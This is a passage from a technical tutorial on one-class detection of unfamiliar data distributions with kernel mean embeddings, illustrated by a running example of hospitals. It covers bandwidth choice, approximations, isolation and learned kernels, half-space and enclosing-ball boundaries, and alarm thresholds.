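$$k(x, y) = x^{\top} y + \epsilon\, \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x - y \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad \epsilon > 0.$$

The first term gives extra weight to the mean, and the Gaussian term keeps the kernel characteristic.

For categorical data such as diagnosis codes, one can use a kernel that is 1 when two codes match and 0 otherwise. The embedding is then the list of proportions of each code, which fully describes the distribution. Muandet and colleagues also list kernels for text strings, which count the substrings that two strings share.

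### Which bandwidth

The bandwidth affects both the distance between two distributions and the size of the sampling error. The table uses the closed form to compare three bandwidths in the running example. The last column gives the batch size at which the expected squared error of an embedding from N(0, 1) equals the squared MMD to the sixth hospital.

| Bandwidth σ | Squared MMD from N(0, 1) to the sixth hospital | Squared MMD from N(0, 1) to N(0.5, 1), the most extreme familiar hospital | Batch size at which error equals distance to the sixth hospital |
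|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0324 | 0.0085 | 29 |
| 1 | 0.0605 | 0.0471 | 7 |
| 10 | 0.00004 | 0.0024 | 240 |

At bandwidth 10, nearly all pairs of samples have a similarity close to 1, and the embedding captures little beyond the mean. The most extreme familiar hospital is about 60 times as far from the middle one, in squared distance, as the sixth hospital is, so a ball wide enough for the familiar hospitals would also contain the sixth, even with more data. At bandwidth 0.1, most pairs have a similarity close to 0 and the embedding is noisy, so the batch has to be four times as large as at bandwidth 1. But once the batch is large enough, the sixth hospital stands out more clearly from the familiar ones. The bandwidth with the least noise is therefore not necessarily the best for the one-class test.

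Muandet and colleagues explain the role of the kernel in terms of frequencies. For a kernel that depends only on x − y,

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P, Q) = \int \left|\psi_P(\omega) - \psi_Q(\omega)\right|^2 \Lambda(\omega)\, d\omega, \qquad \psi_P(\omega) = \mathbb{E}_{X \sim P}\left[e^{i\omega X}\right],$$

where $\psi_P$ is the characteristic function of P, which describes the distribution as a sum of waves, and Λ is the weight that the kernel gives to each frequency ω. For a Gaussian kernel, Λ is a normal density with standard deviation 1/σ. The middle hospital and the sixth differ most at a frequency of about 1.9. A bandwidth of 10 puts almost all its weight below 0.3 and misses the difference. A bandwidth of 0.1 puts more than half its weight above 6, where both characteristic functions are close to zero and a finite sample adds only noise.

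### The median heuristic and its failures

The most common way to choose σ is the median heuristic, which sets it to the median distance between pairs of samples. For the pooled data of the five training hospitals, this gives 0.99, almost the same as the bandwidth of 1 in the example. According to *Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs* (2015), σ² is about twice the sum of the features' variances when there are many features. For 512 features, each with variance 1, σ would be about 32.

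The median heuristic rests more on experience than on theory. Garreau, Jitkrittum and Kanagawa (2017), in *Large sample analysis of the median heuristic*, proved that the chosen bandwidth converges as the sample grows, but noted that little theory explained why the heuristic works. *A Martingale Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2025) uses it in every experiment because it performs well in practice, but acknowledges that the paper's own theory does not support the choice.

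When data form several clusters, the median distance can be too large a bandwidth to detect changes within a cluster. Suppose a blood sample contains equal numbers of three cell types, with measurements centred on 0, 10 and 20 and a standard deviation of 1 within each type. Two-thirds of all pairs of cells are of different types, so the median distance is about 9.5. At that bandwidth, halving the spread within one type barely changes the embedding, much as in the bottom row of the table.

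An experiment in *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* (2025) shows how much power the MMD test can lose when the bandwidth is poorly chosen. The test checked whether two distributions were farther apart than a tolerance. In two dimensions, the tolerance was set using a pair of Gaussians with means 0.2 apart and variance 0.30. The pair to detect had the same gap between its means but a variance of 0.10, so it overlapped less. With 150 samples from each distribution, the test detected this pair in 33 per cent of runs at the median bandwidth, 90 per cent at 0.3 times the median and 4 per cent at twice the median.

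A larger bandwidth is sometimes better, however. *Conditional Distributional Treatment Effects* (2026), which tests whether a treatment changes the distribution of an outcome differently for different people, found that bandwidths moderately above the median gave more power when the effect varied smoothly.

The median heuristic can also fail in high dimensions. *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (2014) analyses two Laplace distributions that differ only in their means, using a Laplace kernel. In this case, the heuristic makes the squared MMD shrink exponentially with the square root of the number of dimensions. By the paper's approximation, the squared MMD at 100 dimensions is about 500 times smaller than with a bandwidth ten times as large, while the sampling error is almost the same. In another of the paper's examples the median heuristic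 maximises the MMD, so the number of dimensions alone does not determine whether the heuristic will fail.

Another problem is that the median depends on the data. *Composite goodness-of-fit test with the Kernel Stein Discrepancy* (2025) uses a fixed bandwidth because a data-dependent one could change the distribution of the test statistic and so invalidate the test's threshold. In the one-class test, the analyst should compute σ only once, from the training datasets. Recomputing it with the test batch would change all the embeddings, but the boundary would still be the one fitted to the old embeddings.

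In two-sample testing, analysts can instead choose the bandwidth that maximises the test's power on a separate part of the data. In the one-class test, they have no unfamiliar batches to optimise against. They can simulate some by halving the spread of a training dataset or changing its mix of patients, but a bandwidth chosen this way favours the changes they thought of.

Combining several bandwidths is safer than using one. *Conditional Distributional Treatment Effects* recommends the median as a baseline, and a grid around it when computing time allows. *Regularization vs. Convolution in Kernel-Based Hypothesis Testing* (2026) proves that a two-sample test using a grid of values for both the bandwidth and a second smoothing setting comes close to the best achievable performance, even when the type of difference is not known in advance. With some less smooth kernels, a single bandwidth is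 enough in theory, but the paper still recommends the full grid.

For the one-class test, the simplest way to do this is to average the kernels, since an average of kernels is also a kernel. In the example, an equal mixture of bandwidths 0.1, 1 and 10 reaches the break-even point at about 15 samples. That is twice as many as needed for bandwidth 1, but far fewer than the 240 needed for bandwidth 10.

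### Computing the embeddings

Comparing every sample with every other takes a lot of computation, and the amount quadruples when each dataset doubles in size. A hundred datasets of 1,000 samples contain 100,000 samples in all, so the full table of inner products requires 10¹⁰ kernel evaluations, or about half that by symmetry.

Random Fourier features, which Rahimi and Recht introduced in 2007, avoid the comparison of pairs. They replace the infinitely many coordinates of the Gaussian kernel's feature map with D random waves:

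1. Draw D random frequencies $\omega_1, \dots, \omega_D$ from the kernel's weight Λ, which for a Gaussian kernel means normal draws with standard deviation 1/σ in each dimension. Draw D random shifts $u_1, \dots, u_D$ between 0 and 2π.
2. Turn each sample into the vector $z(x) = \sqrt{2/D}\,\big(\cos(\omega_1^{\top}x + u_1), \dots, \cos(\omega_D^{\top}x + u_D)\big)$. The ordinary inner product of z(x) and z(y) is then approximately k(x, y).
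3. Average the vectors over each dataset. The result is a list of D numbers that approximates the dataset's embedding.

With D = 2,000, the 100,000 samples need 2 × 10⁸ cosines, a fiftieth of the full count, and the inner products between the 100 average vectors add little computation. In the running example, the approximate squared MMD between the middle hospital and the sixth varies around 0.0605 with a standard deviation of 0.0022 across draws of the frequencies, an error of about 4 per cent. All datasets have to use the same frequencies and shifts. A new hospital can then send its 2,000 averages instead of individual records.

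The approximation loses the guarantee of a characteristic kernel, because 2,000 averages cannot distinguish all possible distributions. The Nyström method compares each sample with a small set of training samples, called landmarks, instead of random waves. It adapts to the training data, but a change in a region without landmarks may have little effect on the embedding.

### Gaussian kernels on deep features

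A plain Gaussian kernel can fail on the hidden features of a neural network. In *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2024) studied a per-sample detector that finds the main directions in which training features vary in the kernel's space. It scores each new input by how much of it lies outside those directions. They tested the detector on features from a network trained on ImageNet, using four collections of unfamiliar images.

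| Kernel | Average AUROC | Unfamiliar images accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary principal components) | 57.5% | 84.4% |
| Gaussian | 50.6% | 94.9% |
| Cosine | 83.9% | 58.4% |
| Cosine-Gaussian | 87.5% | 48.6% |

At the threshold used in the last column, which accepts 95 per cent of familiar images, the Gaussian kernel did no better than chance. The cosine kernel first scales each feature vector to length 1, and the cosine-Gaussian kernel applies a Gaussian kernel to the scaled vectors. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in an extended version of *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, attribute much of the improvement to this scaling. Familiar and unfamiliar images have vectors of different lengths, which interferes with subtracting the training average from each input.

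This explanation may not apply to mean embeddings, which do not involve that step. The near-chance result could also come from too small a bandwidth, which makes the similarity between any two different inputs close to zero and leaves the detector no structure to learn from. Even so, scaling the vectors to length 1 is a precaution that takes little computation. Distances between the scaled vectors never exceed 2, which makes the bandwidth easier to choose. However, the original length can carry information about a shift, so it is worth adding back as a separate feature.

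### The isolation kernel

With a Gaussian kernel, a distance of 1 means the same similarity everywhere, whether the samples lie in a crowded region or a sparse one. Ting, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Isolation Distributional Kernel*, consider this a major weakness for anomaly detection and instead build a kernel from the data:

1. Draw a small number ψ of samples at random from a reference dataset, here the pooled training data, to serve as centres.
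2. Surround each centre with a sphere whose radius is the distance to the nearest other centre. A point inside two spheres belongs to the one with the closer centre, and a point outside all the spheres belongs to none.
3. Repeat the first two steps t times with new centres.
4. Define k(x, y) as the fraction of the t rounds in which x and y belong to the same sphere.

Spheres are larger where data are sparse, so two samples a given distance apart count as more similar there than in a crowded region. A dataset's embedding consists of the fraction of its samples in each sphere. Suppose one round draws the centres 0, 0.5 and 2, with radii 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. The three spheres then contain 29, 24 and 16 per cent of the samples from N(0, 1), but 53, 29 and 2 per cent of those from the sixth hospital.

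The embedding has exactly tψ coordinates, so it needs no approximation, and the computing time grows in proportion to the number of samples. Ting and colleagues report better detection with this kernel than with Gaussian ones. They also prove that it is characteristic, although with a finite number of rounds the embedding contains only finitely many fractions, so some different distributions will have the same embedding. Points outside every sphere have a similarity of 0 to themselves, so the average of k(X, X) has to replace the 1 in the sampling error formula (1 − ‖μ‖²)/n.

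### Learning the kernel

Kachaiev and Recanatesi learn the features that enter the kernel, using datasets without labels. A neural network, the encoder, maps each sample to a point on a sphere. A Gaussian kernel on the sphere gives each dataset a mean embedding $\mu_i$, and a second Gaussian kernel then measures the similarity between whole datasets:

$$K_{ij} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert \mu_i - \mu_j \rVert^2\right), \qquad \text{loss} = \log\!\left(\frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} K_{ij}^2\right),$$

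where λ sets how fast the similarity between datasets falls with distance. The loss is 0 when all M datasets share one point and approaches −log M as they move far apart. For five hospitals it therefore ranges from 0 down towards −1.61. Training lowers the loss, which is the same as raising a measure of entropy, and this gives the method the name maximum kernel entropy. It pulls the samples within each dataset together and pushes different datasets apart.

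Kachaiev and Recanatesi designed the method for classifying distributions, where a wide separation between datasets is useful. That separation could make a one-class test less reliable, because ordinary differences between hospitals should count as familiar. An encoder trained on five hospitals may learn to recognise each by its scanner or record format, since any feature that separates them lowers the loss. A new hospital would then look unfamiliar because of its equipment alone. Before using a learned kernel, an analyst should therefore leave some familiar hospitals out of the encoder's training and check that their embeddings fall among those of the hospitals it was trained on.

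## Fitting a one-class boundary around the training distributions

Once each training dataset is a point in the RKHS, the analyst needs a boundary that separates the region around those points from the rest of the space. The OCSMM draws a flat boundary between the points and the origin and accepts the half-space on the side away from the origin. The main alternative is the smallest enclosing ball, which accepts everything within a fixed distance of a fitted centre. Both methods need only the inner products $K_{ij} = \langle \mu_i, \mu_j \rangle$, where $\mu_i$ is the embedding of training distribution $P_i$. They can still classify the same batch differently, as they do for the sixth hospital.

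### The half-space

A direction w in the RKHS and an offset ρ define a half-space, the set of points μ with $\langle w, \mu \rangle \ge \rho$. Muandet and Schölkopf choose them by solving

$$\min_{w,\,\rho,\,\xi}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2 - \rho + \frac{1}{\nu M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\xi_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \langle w, \mu_i \rangle \ge \rho - \xi_i,\ \ \xi_i \ge 0 .$$

The boundary lies at distance ρ/‖w‖ from the origin, so a small w and a large ρ move it towards the training points. The slack $\xi_i$ measures how far a training point falls short of the boundary, and the setting ν (nu) determines the penalty for each shortfall. With a Gaussian kernel, all inner products between embeddings are positive, so the training points all lie on one side of the origin and a separating boundary always exists.

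This is the primal problem. To solve it, attach a weight $\alpha_i \ge 0$ to each training constraint and a weight $\beta_i \ge 0$ to each condition $\xi_i \ge 0$, and subtract the weighted constraints from the objective:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2 - \rho + \frac{1}{\nu M}\sum_i \xi_i - \sum_i \alpha_i\big(\langle w, \mu_i \rangle - \rho + \xi_i\big) - \sum_i \beta_i \xi_i .$$

At the solution, the derivatives of L are zero, which gives three conditions:

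1. The derivative in w gives $w = \sum_i \alpha_i \mu_i$, so the direction is a weighted sum of training embeddings.
2. The derivative in ρ gives $\sum_i \alpha_i = 1$, so the sum is a weighted average.
3. The derivative in $\xi_i$ gives $\alpha_i + \beta_i = 1/(\nu M)$, so no weight can exceed $1/(\nu M)$.

Substituting these conditions into L leaves the dual problem, which involves only the M weights:

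$$\min_{\alpha}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} \alpha_i \alpha_j K_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0 \le \alpha_i \le \frac{1}{\nu M},\ \ \sum_i \alpha_i = 1 .$$

The dual therefore looks for the weighted average of the training embeddings that lies closest to the origin. Standard software for quadratic programs solves it. For a test batch with distribution Q, the score and the decision rule are

$$s(Q) = \sum_i \alpha_i \langle \mu_i, \mu_Q \rangle, \qquad \text{alarm if } s(Q) < \rho .$$

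The offset ρ equals the score of any training distribution whose weight lies strictly between 0 and the cap. The analyst solves the dual once, and scoring each new batch then takes only a weighted sum. *Novelty detection on path space* (2025) applies the one-class support vector machine to paths and recommends it for this reason when there are many candidates to test.

### The smallest enclosing ball

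The ball has a centre c and a radius R. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Out-of-Distribution Stochastic Optimization*, fit it to distributions in order to make decisions before any data arrive, such as how much of a new coffee product to stock when only similar products have a sales history. Their primal problem is

$$\min_{R,\,c,\,\xi}\ R^2 + \frac{1}{\nu M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\xi_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \mu_i - c \rVert^2 \le R^2 + \xi_i,\ \ \xi_i \ge 0 .$$

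The same steps lead to the dual. The derivative in R² makes the weights sum to 1, the derivative in c gives $c = \sum_i \alpha_i \mu_i$, and the derivative in $\xi_i$ gives the same cap as before. What remains is

$$\max_{\alpha}\ \sum_i \alpha_i K_{ii} - \sum_{i,j}\alpha_i\alpha_j K_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0 \le \alpha_i \le \frac{1}{\nu M},\ \ \sum_i \alpha_i = 1 .$$

The batch sets off an alarm if its squared distance from the centre exceeds R²:

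$$\lVert \mu_Q - c \rVert^2 = \langle \mu_Q, \mu_Q \rangle - 2\,s(Q) + \sum_{i,j}\alpha_i\alpha_j K_{ij} > R^2 .$$

The squared radius is the squared distance from the centre to any training distribution whose weight lies strictly between 0 and the cap.

The two duals differ only in the term $\sum_i \alpha_i K_{ii}$, which gives extra weight to datasets whose own samples resemble each other. If all the training embeddings have the same length, this term is constant and both duals have the same solution. The decision rules can still differ, because the ball's rule also uses the batch's similarity to itself, $\langle \mu_Q, \mu_Q \rangle$.

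### Slack, support measures and nu

A training distribution with a positive weight is a support measure, and it lies on the boundary or outside it. Any distribution strictly outside has the maximum weight, $1/(\nu M)$. If a distribution has weight zero, deleting its dataset and refitting with the same cap on the weights would give the same boundary.

These facts imply the nu-property for both forms. The weights sum to 1, and none exceeds $1/(\nu M)$. At most νM distributions can have this maximum weight, so at most a fraction ν of the training distributions can lie outside the boundary. At least νM distributions must have nonzero weight for the sum to reach 1, so at least a fraction ν are support measures. With 20 hospitals and ν = 0.1, at most two lie outside the boundary and at least two are support measures.

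Leaving some hospitals outside the boundary is useful if the training data may contain odd ones, such as a hospital that recorded its measurements in the wrong units. But ν is a crude control when M is small. If ν is below 1/M, the cap exceeds 1 and has no effect, so ν = 0.1 and ν = 0.01 give the same boundary for five hospitals. ν limits the share of training distributions outside the boundary, which is not the same as the false-alarm rate. Statements about new distributions need the further arguments that belong with the alarm threshold.

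The fitted boundary also depends on how well the datasets represent their distributions. Li, Xu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of distributions, the errors in the centre and the squared radius shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{\bar n}$, where

$$\bar n = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{M} \frac{1}{n_i}\Big)^{-1} .$$

For five hospitals with 10,000 patients each, $\bar n$ is 2,000. If one of them has only 50 patients, $\bar n$ falls to 49. The result is an upper bound. A small dataset may do no harm if its weight is zero, but it can shift the whole boundary if it is a support measure.

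### A worked example with three hospitals

Three training hospitals, N(−1, 1), N(0, 1) and N(1, 1), are few enough to fit by hand. With bandwidth 1 and exact embeddings, their inner products depend only on the gap d between the means:

$$K(d) = \frac{1}{\sqrt 3}\,e^{-d^2/6}, \qquad K(0) = 0.5774,\quad K(1) = 0.4887,\quad K(2) = 0.2964 .$$

All three embeddings have the same length, so both forms have the same weights. By symmetry these are a, 1 − 2a and a, and the quantity to minimise is

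$$\sum_{i,j} \alpha_i\alpha_j K_{ij} = 0.5774 - 0.3545\,a + 0.1472\,a^2 .$$

This falls until a = 1.2, but a cannot exceed 1/2 without making the middle weight negative. The weights are therefore 1/2, 0 and 1/2, and the minimum is 0.4369. The half-space offset is the score of either outer hospital, (0.5774 + 0.2964)/2 = 0.4369. The squared radius of the ball is 0.5774 − 0.4369 = 0.1405.

Any ν below 2/3 gives this boundary, because the cap is then above 1/2. At ν = 0.8 the cap is 0.417, and the weights become 0.417, 0.167 and 0.417. The middle hospital sits on the boundary and both outer hospitals fall outside it. The outer hospitals are two-thirds of the training distributions, which is within the limit of 0.8.

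The table shows the results of applying the boundary without slack to the training hospitals, the sixth hospital and a hospital whose data have a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1.

| Distribution | Half-space score (alarm below 0.4369) | Squared distance from ball centre (alarm above 0.1405) |
|---|---|---|
| N(−1, 1) and N(1, 1), training | 0.437, on the boundary | 0.1405, on the boundary |
| N(0, 1), training | 0.489, accepted | 0.037, accepted |
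| N(0, 0.25), the sixth hospital | 0.534, accepted | 0.186, alarm |
| N(0, 4), twice the usual spread | 0.376, alarm | 0.019, accepted |

The ball flags the sixth hospital, but the half-space accepts it and gives it a higher score than N(0, 1), one of the training distributions. The half-space flags the hospital with twice the usual spread, which the ball accepts and places closer to the centre than any training hospital.

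### Why the two forms disagree

The half-space score is an average of scores for single samples. Since $\langle \mu_i, k(x, \cdot) \rangle = \mu_i(x)$, the score of a batch $x_1, \dots, x_n$ is

$$s(Q) = \Big\langle w,\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} k(x_j, \cdot)\Big\rangle = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w(x_j), \qquad w(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, \mu_i(x) .$$

For the three hospitals, this function is

$$w(x) = \frac{1}{2\sqrt2}\Big(e^{-(x+1)^2/4} + e^{-(x-1)^2/4}\Big),$$

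a single hump with a height of 0.551 at x = 0, 0.484 at ±1 and 0.313 at ±2. A batch scores well if its values are near the top of the hump, and the sixth hospital's values are nearer the top than those of N(0, 1). A faulty machine that returned 0 for every patient would get the highest possible score. Any batch with all its values between −1.3 and 1.3 passes, however those values are distributed.

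Also raising an alarm for scores above the training range would catch both the sixth hospital and the faulty machine. The underlying limit would remain, because two very different batches can have the same average of w.

The ball also uses the similarity between samples within the batch, $\langle \mu_Q, \mu_Q \rangle$. This is 0.816 for the sixth hospital and 0.577 for each training hospital, a large enough difference to put the sixth hospital outside the ball. For N(0, 4) it is 0.333, which brings that hospital closer to the centre. The centre is also the embedding of an equal mixture of the two outer hospitals, a distribution with variance 2, so the ball accepts that mixture and distributions close to it.

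How serious this is depends on how far apart the training hospitals are. For the five hospitals in the running example, with means between −0.4 and 0.4, the fitted ball has a radius of 0.171. The sixth hospital and N(0, 4) are 0.279 and 0.275 from the ball's centre, so the ball flags both. The half-space still accepts the sixth hospital.

For small batches, the diagonal entries in the within-batch term inflate the estimated squared distance, so a batch of four patients from the middle of the three hospitals lies outside the ball on average. The half-space score does not have this bias.

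### The link to density estimation

With a Gaussian kernel, $\mu_i(x)$ is proportional to the density of $P_i$ at x after blurring with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. The function w is therefore a blurred density for a weighted mixture of the training distributions, and the half-space score is the average of w over the batch. The half-space fails to detect the sixth hospital for the same reason that a high density under a generative model can be misleading.

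At ν = 1 the cap is 1/M, so every weight must equal 1/M. If each training item is a single sample, w is then the ordinary kernel density estimate, which places a bump on each sample and averages the bumps. For training distributions $N(m_i, v_i)$, Muandet and Schölkopf show that the bumps have different widths:

$$w(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + v_i}}\, \exp\!\left(-\frac{(x - m_i)^2}{2(\sigma^2 + v_i)}\right) .$$

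Statisticians call this a variable kernel density estimate. If the training items are measurements with error margins, a less certain measurement gets a wider, lower bump. Setting ν below 1 can give a sparser estimate that uses only the support measures.

Setting ν = 1 in a one-class test avoids the optimisation but leaves the offset ρ undetermined. Any ρ at or above the highest training score solves the primal problem equally well, so the analyst has to set the threshold separately. At ν = 1, the middle of the three hospitals scores 0.518 and the outer two each score 0.454. The sixth hospital scores 0.578, again the highest.

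### Scaling the embeddings to unit length

The two forms coincide if every embedding, including the batch's, has length 1. The squared distance from the centre then becomes

$$\lVert \mu_Q - c \rVert^2 = 1 - 2\,s(Q) + \lVert c \rVert^2 ,$$

so a batch lies outside the ball exactly when its score falls below a fixed value. To achieve this, Muandet and Schölkopf divide each inner product by the lengths of both embeddings:

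$$\tilde K(P, Q) = \frac{\langle \mu_P, \mu_Q\rangle}{\lVert \mu_P \rVert\,\lVert \mu_Q \rVert} .$$

*Support Measure Data Description* likewise describes an enclosing ball for distributions and a version with scaled data, for kernels that depend only on x − y.

It may seem that discarding the lengths would make some distributions indistinguishable. For a Gaussian kernel it does not. Suppose P and Q have the same scaled embedding. Then $\mu_P = a\,\mu_Q$ for some positive number a, so the difference P − aQ has an embedding of zero. The Gaussian kernel is integrally strictly positive definite, as Li, Xu and colleagues note, which means that

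$$\iint k(x, y)\, d\eta(x)\, d\eta(y) > 0$$

for every finite signed measure η other than zero. A signed measure is a difference such as P − aQ, which can assign negative amounts to some regions. An embedding of zero would make the integral zero, so P − aQ must itself be zero. Both P and Q have a total probability of 1, hence a = 1 and P = Q.

A characteristic kernel alone would not be enough, because it guarantees only that P − Q has a non-zero embedding when P and Q differ. Muandet and Schölkopf's proof has a gap here because it starts from $\mu_P = \mu_Q$ and omits the lengths of the embeddings.

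A boundary can miss a difference between distributions even when their embeddings preserve it. In the three-hospital example, the scaled half-space narrowly accepts the sixth hospital, whose score is 0.7775 against an offset of 0.7567. The scaled ball also accepts it, because scaling removes the unusual embedding length that led the unscaled ball to flag it. Scaling does lower the sixth hospital's score below that of N(0, 1), which is 0.8465. A hospital with mean 0 now causes an alarm if its standard deviation is below about 0.37, whereas the unscaled half-space accepts it however small its standard deviation.

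In the running example, the scaled boundary fitted to the five hospitals does flag the sixth, because its score of 0.937 is below the offset of 0.949. But Muandet and Schölkopf warn that scaling does not necessarily improve detection.

### A second kernel for curved boundaries

A flat boundary or a single ball may fit poorly if the training distributions form a curve or several clusters. A second Gaussian kernel, this time on the MMD between whole datasets, allows the boundary to bend:

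$$K^{(2)}(P, Q) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\mathrm{MMD}^2(P, Q)}{2\gamma^2}\right) .$$

The analyst uses this table in place of the inner products and solves the same dual. Muandet and Schölkopf did so in their experiments on real data, although their printed formula lacks the minus sign. Every dataset has a second-level similarity of 1 to itself, so the half-space and the ball coincide again. The score is no longer an average over single samples, because the MMD includes the similarity within the batch.

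The second bandwidth γ controls the shape. When γ is large, the exponential is nearly a straight line, and

$$\sum_i \alpha_i K^{(2)}(P_i, Q) \approx 1 - \frac{1}{2\gamma^2}\sum_i \alpha_i \lVert \mu_i - \mu_Q \rVert^2 = \text{constant} - \frac{\lVert \mu_Q - c\rVert^2}{2\gamma^2} .$$

The boundary is then almost the same as the unscaled ball. At γ = 1, the test flags the sixth hospital because its score of 0.850 is below the offset of 0.878, but the test still accepts N(0, 4).

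A smaller γ makes the boundary follow the training points more closely. At γ = 0.3, the weights are 0.404, 0.192 and 0.404, and all three training hospitals lie on the boundary, with a score of 0.494. The sixth hospital scores 0.269 and N(0, 4) scores 0.447, so both trigger an alarm. N(0.5, 1), which lies midway between two training hospitals, scores 0.513 and passes.

At γ = 0.1, however, the accepted region splits into separate pieces around the training hospitals, and N(0.5, 1) is outside all of them. If the analyst has enough hospitals, the best check is to leave some out of the fit and see whether they fall inside the boundary.

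Muandet and Schölkopf set γ equal to the first bandwidth σ. This is hard to justify in general, because σ has the units of the data, whereas the MMD has no units and never exceeds √2 for a Gaussian kernel. Recording a measurement in milligrams instead of grams multiplies σ by 1,000 and leaves every MMD unchanged, so setting γ = σ would make the second kernel almost linear. The median MMD between training datasets is a more natural starting point for γ. It is 0.42 for the three hospitals, and with γ set to that value the test flags the sixth hospital but not N(0, 4).

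### Distance to the nearest training distributions

The boundary does not have to come from a quadratic program. As Cao, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Anomaly Detection Based on Isolation Mechanisms*, point out, any anomaly detector for single points can run on the embeddings. The simplest is a nearest-neighbour rule:

1. Compute the MMD from the test batch to each training dataset.
2. Take the distance to the nearest one, or to the k-th nearest.
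3. Compute the same distance for each training dataset, leaving that dataset out of its own comparison.
4. Raise an alarm if the batch's distance is large by comparison.

In the running example, each of the five training hospitals is 0.088 from its nearest neighbour. The sixth hospital is almost three times as far from its own, at 0.246, so the rule flags it. The rule fails with the three widely spaced hospitals. They are 0.421 from their nearest neighbours, so the sixth hospital's change in spread, which still puts it only 0.246 from N(0, 1), is too small to flag.

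The nearest-neighbour rule works well when the training distributions form clusters. Suppose half the hospitals treat adults and have distributions close to N(0, 1), and the other half treat children and have distributions close to N(3, 1). A single ball around both groups has a radius of about 0.47. A hospital with N(1.5, 1) belongs to neither group but lies 0.37 from the centre, so the ball accepts it. The hospital is 0.60 from the nearest group, far more than the distances between hospitals within a group, so the nearest-neighbour rule flags it.

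The result is also easy to explain to a hospital, since it includes the name of the most similar training hospital. However, if only the nearest neighbour is used, one faulty training dataset makes every batch like it look familiar. A larger k, such as 5, reduces this risk but requires several training distributions in every familiar region.

### The two-level isolation detector

Ting and colleagues apply their isolation kernel twice and avoid optimisation altogether. The first level turns each dataset into a list of the fractions of its samples in randomly placed spheres. The second level repeats the construction with whole datasets as the points:

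1. Draw a few of the M training points at random as centres.
2. Build spheres around them by the same rule as at the first level, and record the share of the M training points in each sphere.
3. Find the sphere that contains the test batch and note its share, or 0 if the batch lies outside all the spheres.
4. Repeat with new centres, for instance 100 times, and average the shares.

A low average means that the batch usually falls outside the spheres or in a sphere with few training distributions. Ting and colleagues rank the groups in an existing collection by this score, so a test for new batches also needs a threshold. Because the spheres adapt to the density of the training distributions, the detector allows more variation among rare kinds of hospital than among common ones.

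The main choice is the number of centres. Cao and colleagues recommend trying powers of 2 up to 1,024, with 100 or 200 rounds, and suggest choosing the number of centres that gives the most stable scores. The kernel is still in use. For example, *A New Framework for Explainable Rare Cell Identification in Single-Cell Transcriptomics Data* (2026) uses it to score anomalies.

With few training distributions, the detector can give different distributions the same score. If we use the MMD as the distance between the three hospitals, the sixth hospital and N(0, 1) fall in the same spheres in every possible round, whether there are two centres or three, so they get the same score.

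### Choosing a boundary for 10, 100 or 1,000 distributions

With 10 training distributions, the unscaled ball is a reasonable first choice. It has no second bandwidth to tune, it can detect a batch with too little spread, and ten points reveal too little about the familiar region's shape to justify a curved boundary. At ν = 0.1, at most one training hospital can fall outside, and a smaller ν changes nothing. The distance to the nearest training hospital is worth reporting alongside the ball's result. The isolation detector is a poor fit because ten points form only 45 different pairs, so most of the 100 rounds with two centres repeat earlier ones.

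With 100 distributions, the second-level kernel becomes practical. The analyst can fit the boundary on 80 hospitals and use the other 20 to check whether γ is too small. A ν of 0.05 allows up to five of the 100 to lie outside the boundary, which keeps a few bad datasets from distorting it. If the hospitals form clusters, a nearest-neighbour rule with k around 5 is a good alternative.

A set of 1,000 distributions is likely to contain clusters of different sizes and densities, which favors methods that use local distances. In Ting and colleagues' artificial example with three clusters of groups, the OCSMM found unusual groups at the outer edges but missed many between the clusters. A second-level kernel with a small γ can also exclude the gaps, but it applies the same γ to dense and sparse clusters.

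Computing time also matters at this size, because the full table of inner products for 1,000 datasets of 1,000 samples takes 10¹² kernel evaluations. When Ting and colleagues increased the number of groups from 1,000 to 10,000, the OCSMM's running time rose 98-fold, while their own detector's rose 12-fold. At 10,000 groups, their detector took 8,864 seconds on a CPU and 216 seconds on a GPU.

Much of this advantage comes from not comparing every pair of samples, which the other methods can also avoid. A Gaussian version of the two-level detector that used landmarks instead of the full table took 25 times as long for ten times as many groups. With 2,000 random Fourier features, the 1,000 datasets need 2 × 10⁹ cosines, and the dual problem then has only 1,000 weights. At this size, the choice therefore depends less on speed than on whether the familiar distributions form one group or many.

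## Setting the alarm threshold and the batch size

A fitted boundary gives every batch a score, but the analyst cannot tell from the fit alone how often a familiar batch will fall outside and cause a false alarm. Setting ν = 0.05 means that at most 5 per cent of the training distributions lie outside the boundary. That limit may not hold for new distributions, because they had no influence on where the boundary went.

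### Why ν is not the false-alarm rate

Suppose hospitals differ only in their means, as in the running example, and ν is too small to exclude any of them. The ball then accepts a new hospital exactly when its mean lies between the smallest and the largest training mean. Among M training hospitals and one new one, each of the M + 1 is equally likely to have the largest mean, and each is equally likely to have the smallest. The new hospital therefore falls outside with probability 2/(M + 1). That is 33 per cent for five training hospitals and 9.5 per cent for 20, and it takes 39 to reach 5 per cent. All the while, ν could be 0.01. (The five hospitals in the running example have a rate of only 20 per cent because their means are more widely spread than five random draws usually are.)

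Muandet and Schölkopf describe ν as the expected fraction of outliers. This suits their task of finding odd groups within a fixed collection, where the groups used to fit the boundary are also the ones being tested.

The share of support measures is a better guide to the false-alarm rate on new distributions. If an analyst left out each training distribution in turn and refitted with the same cap on the weights, only the support measures could fall outside the boundary, because removing a distribution with zero weight does not move it. On average, the false-alarm rate is therefore at most about the share of support measures. If eight of 20 hospitals are support measures, the rate could be as high as 40 per cent. Since ν is only a lower bound on that share, it does not limit how high the false-alarm rate can be.

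### Too few distributions and too few samples

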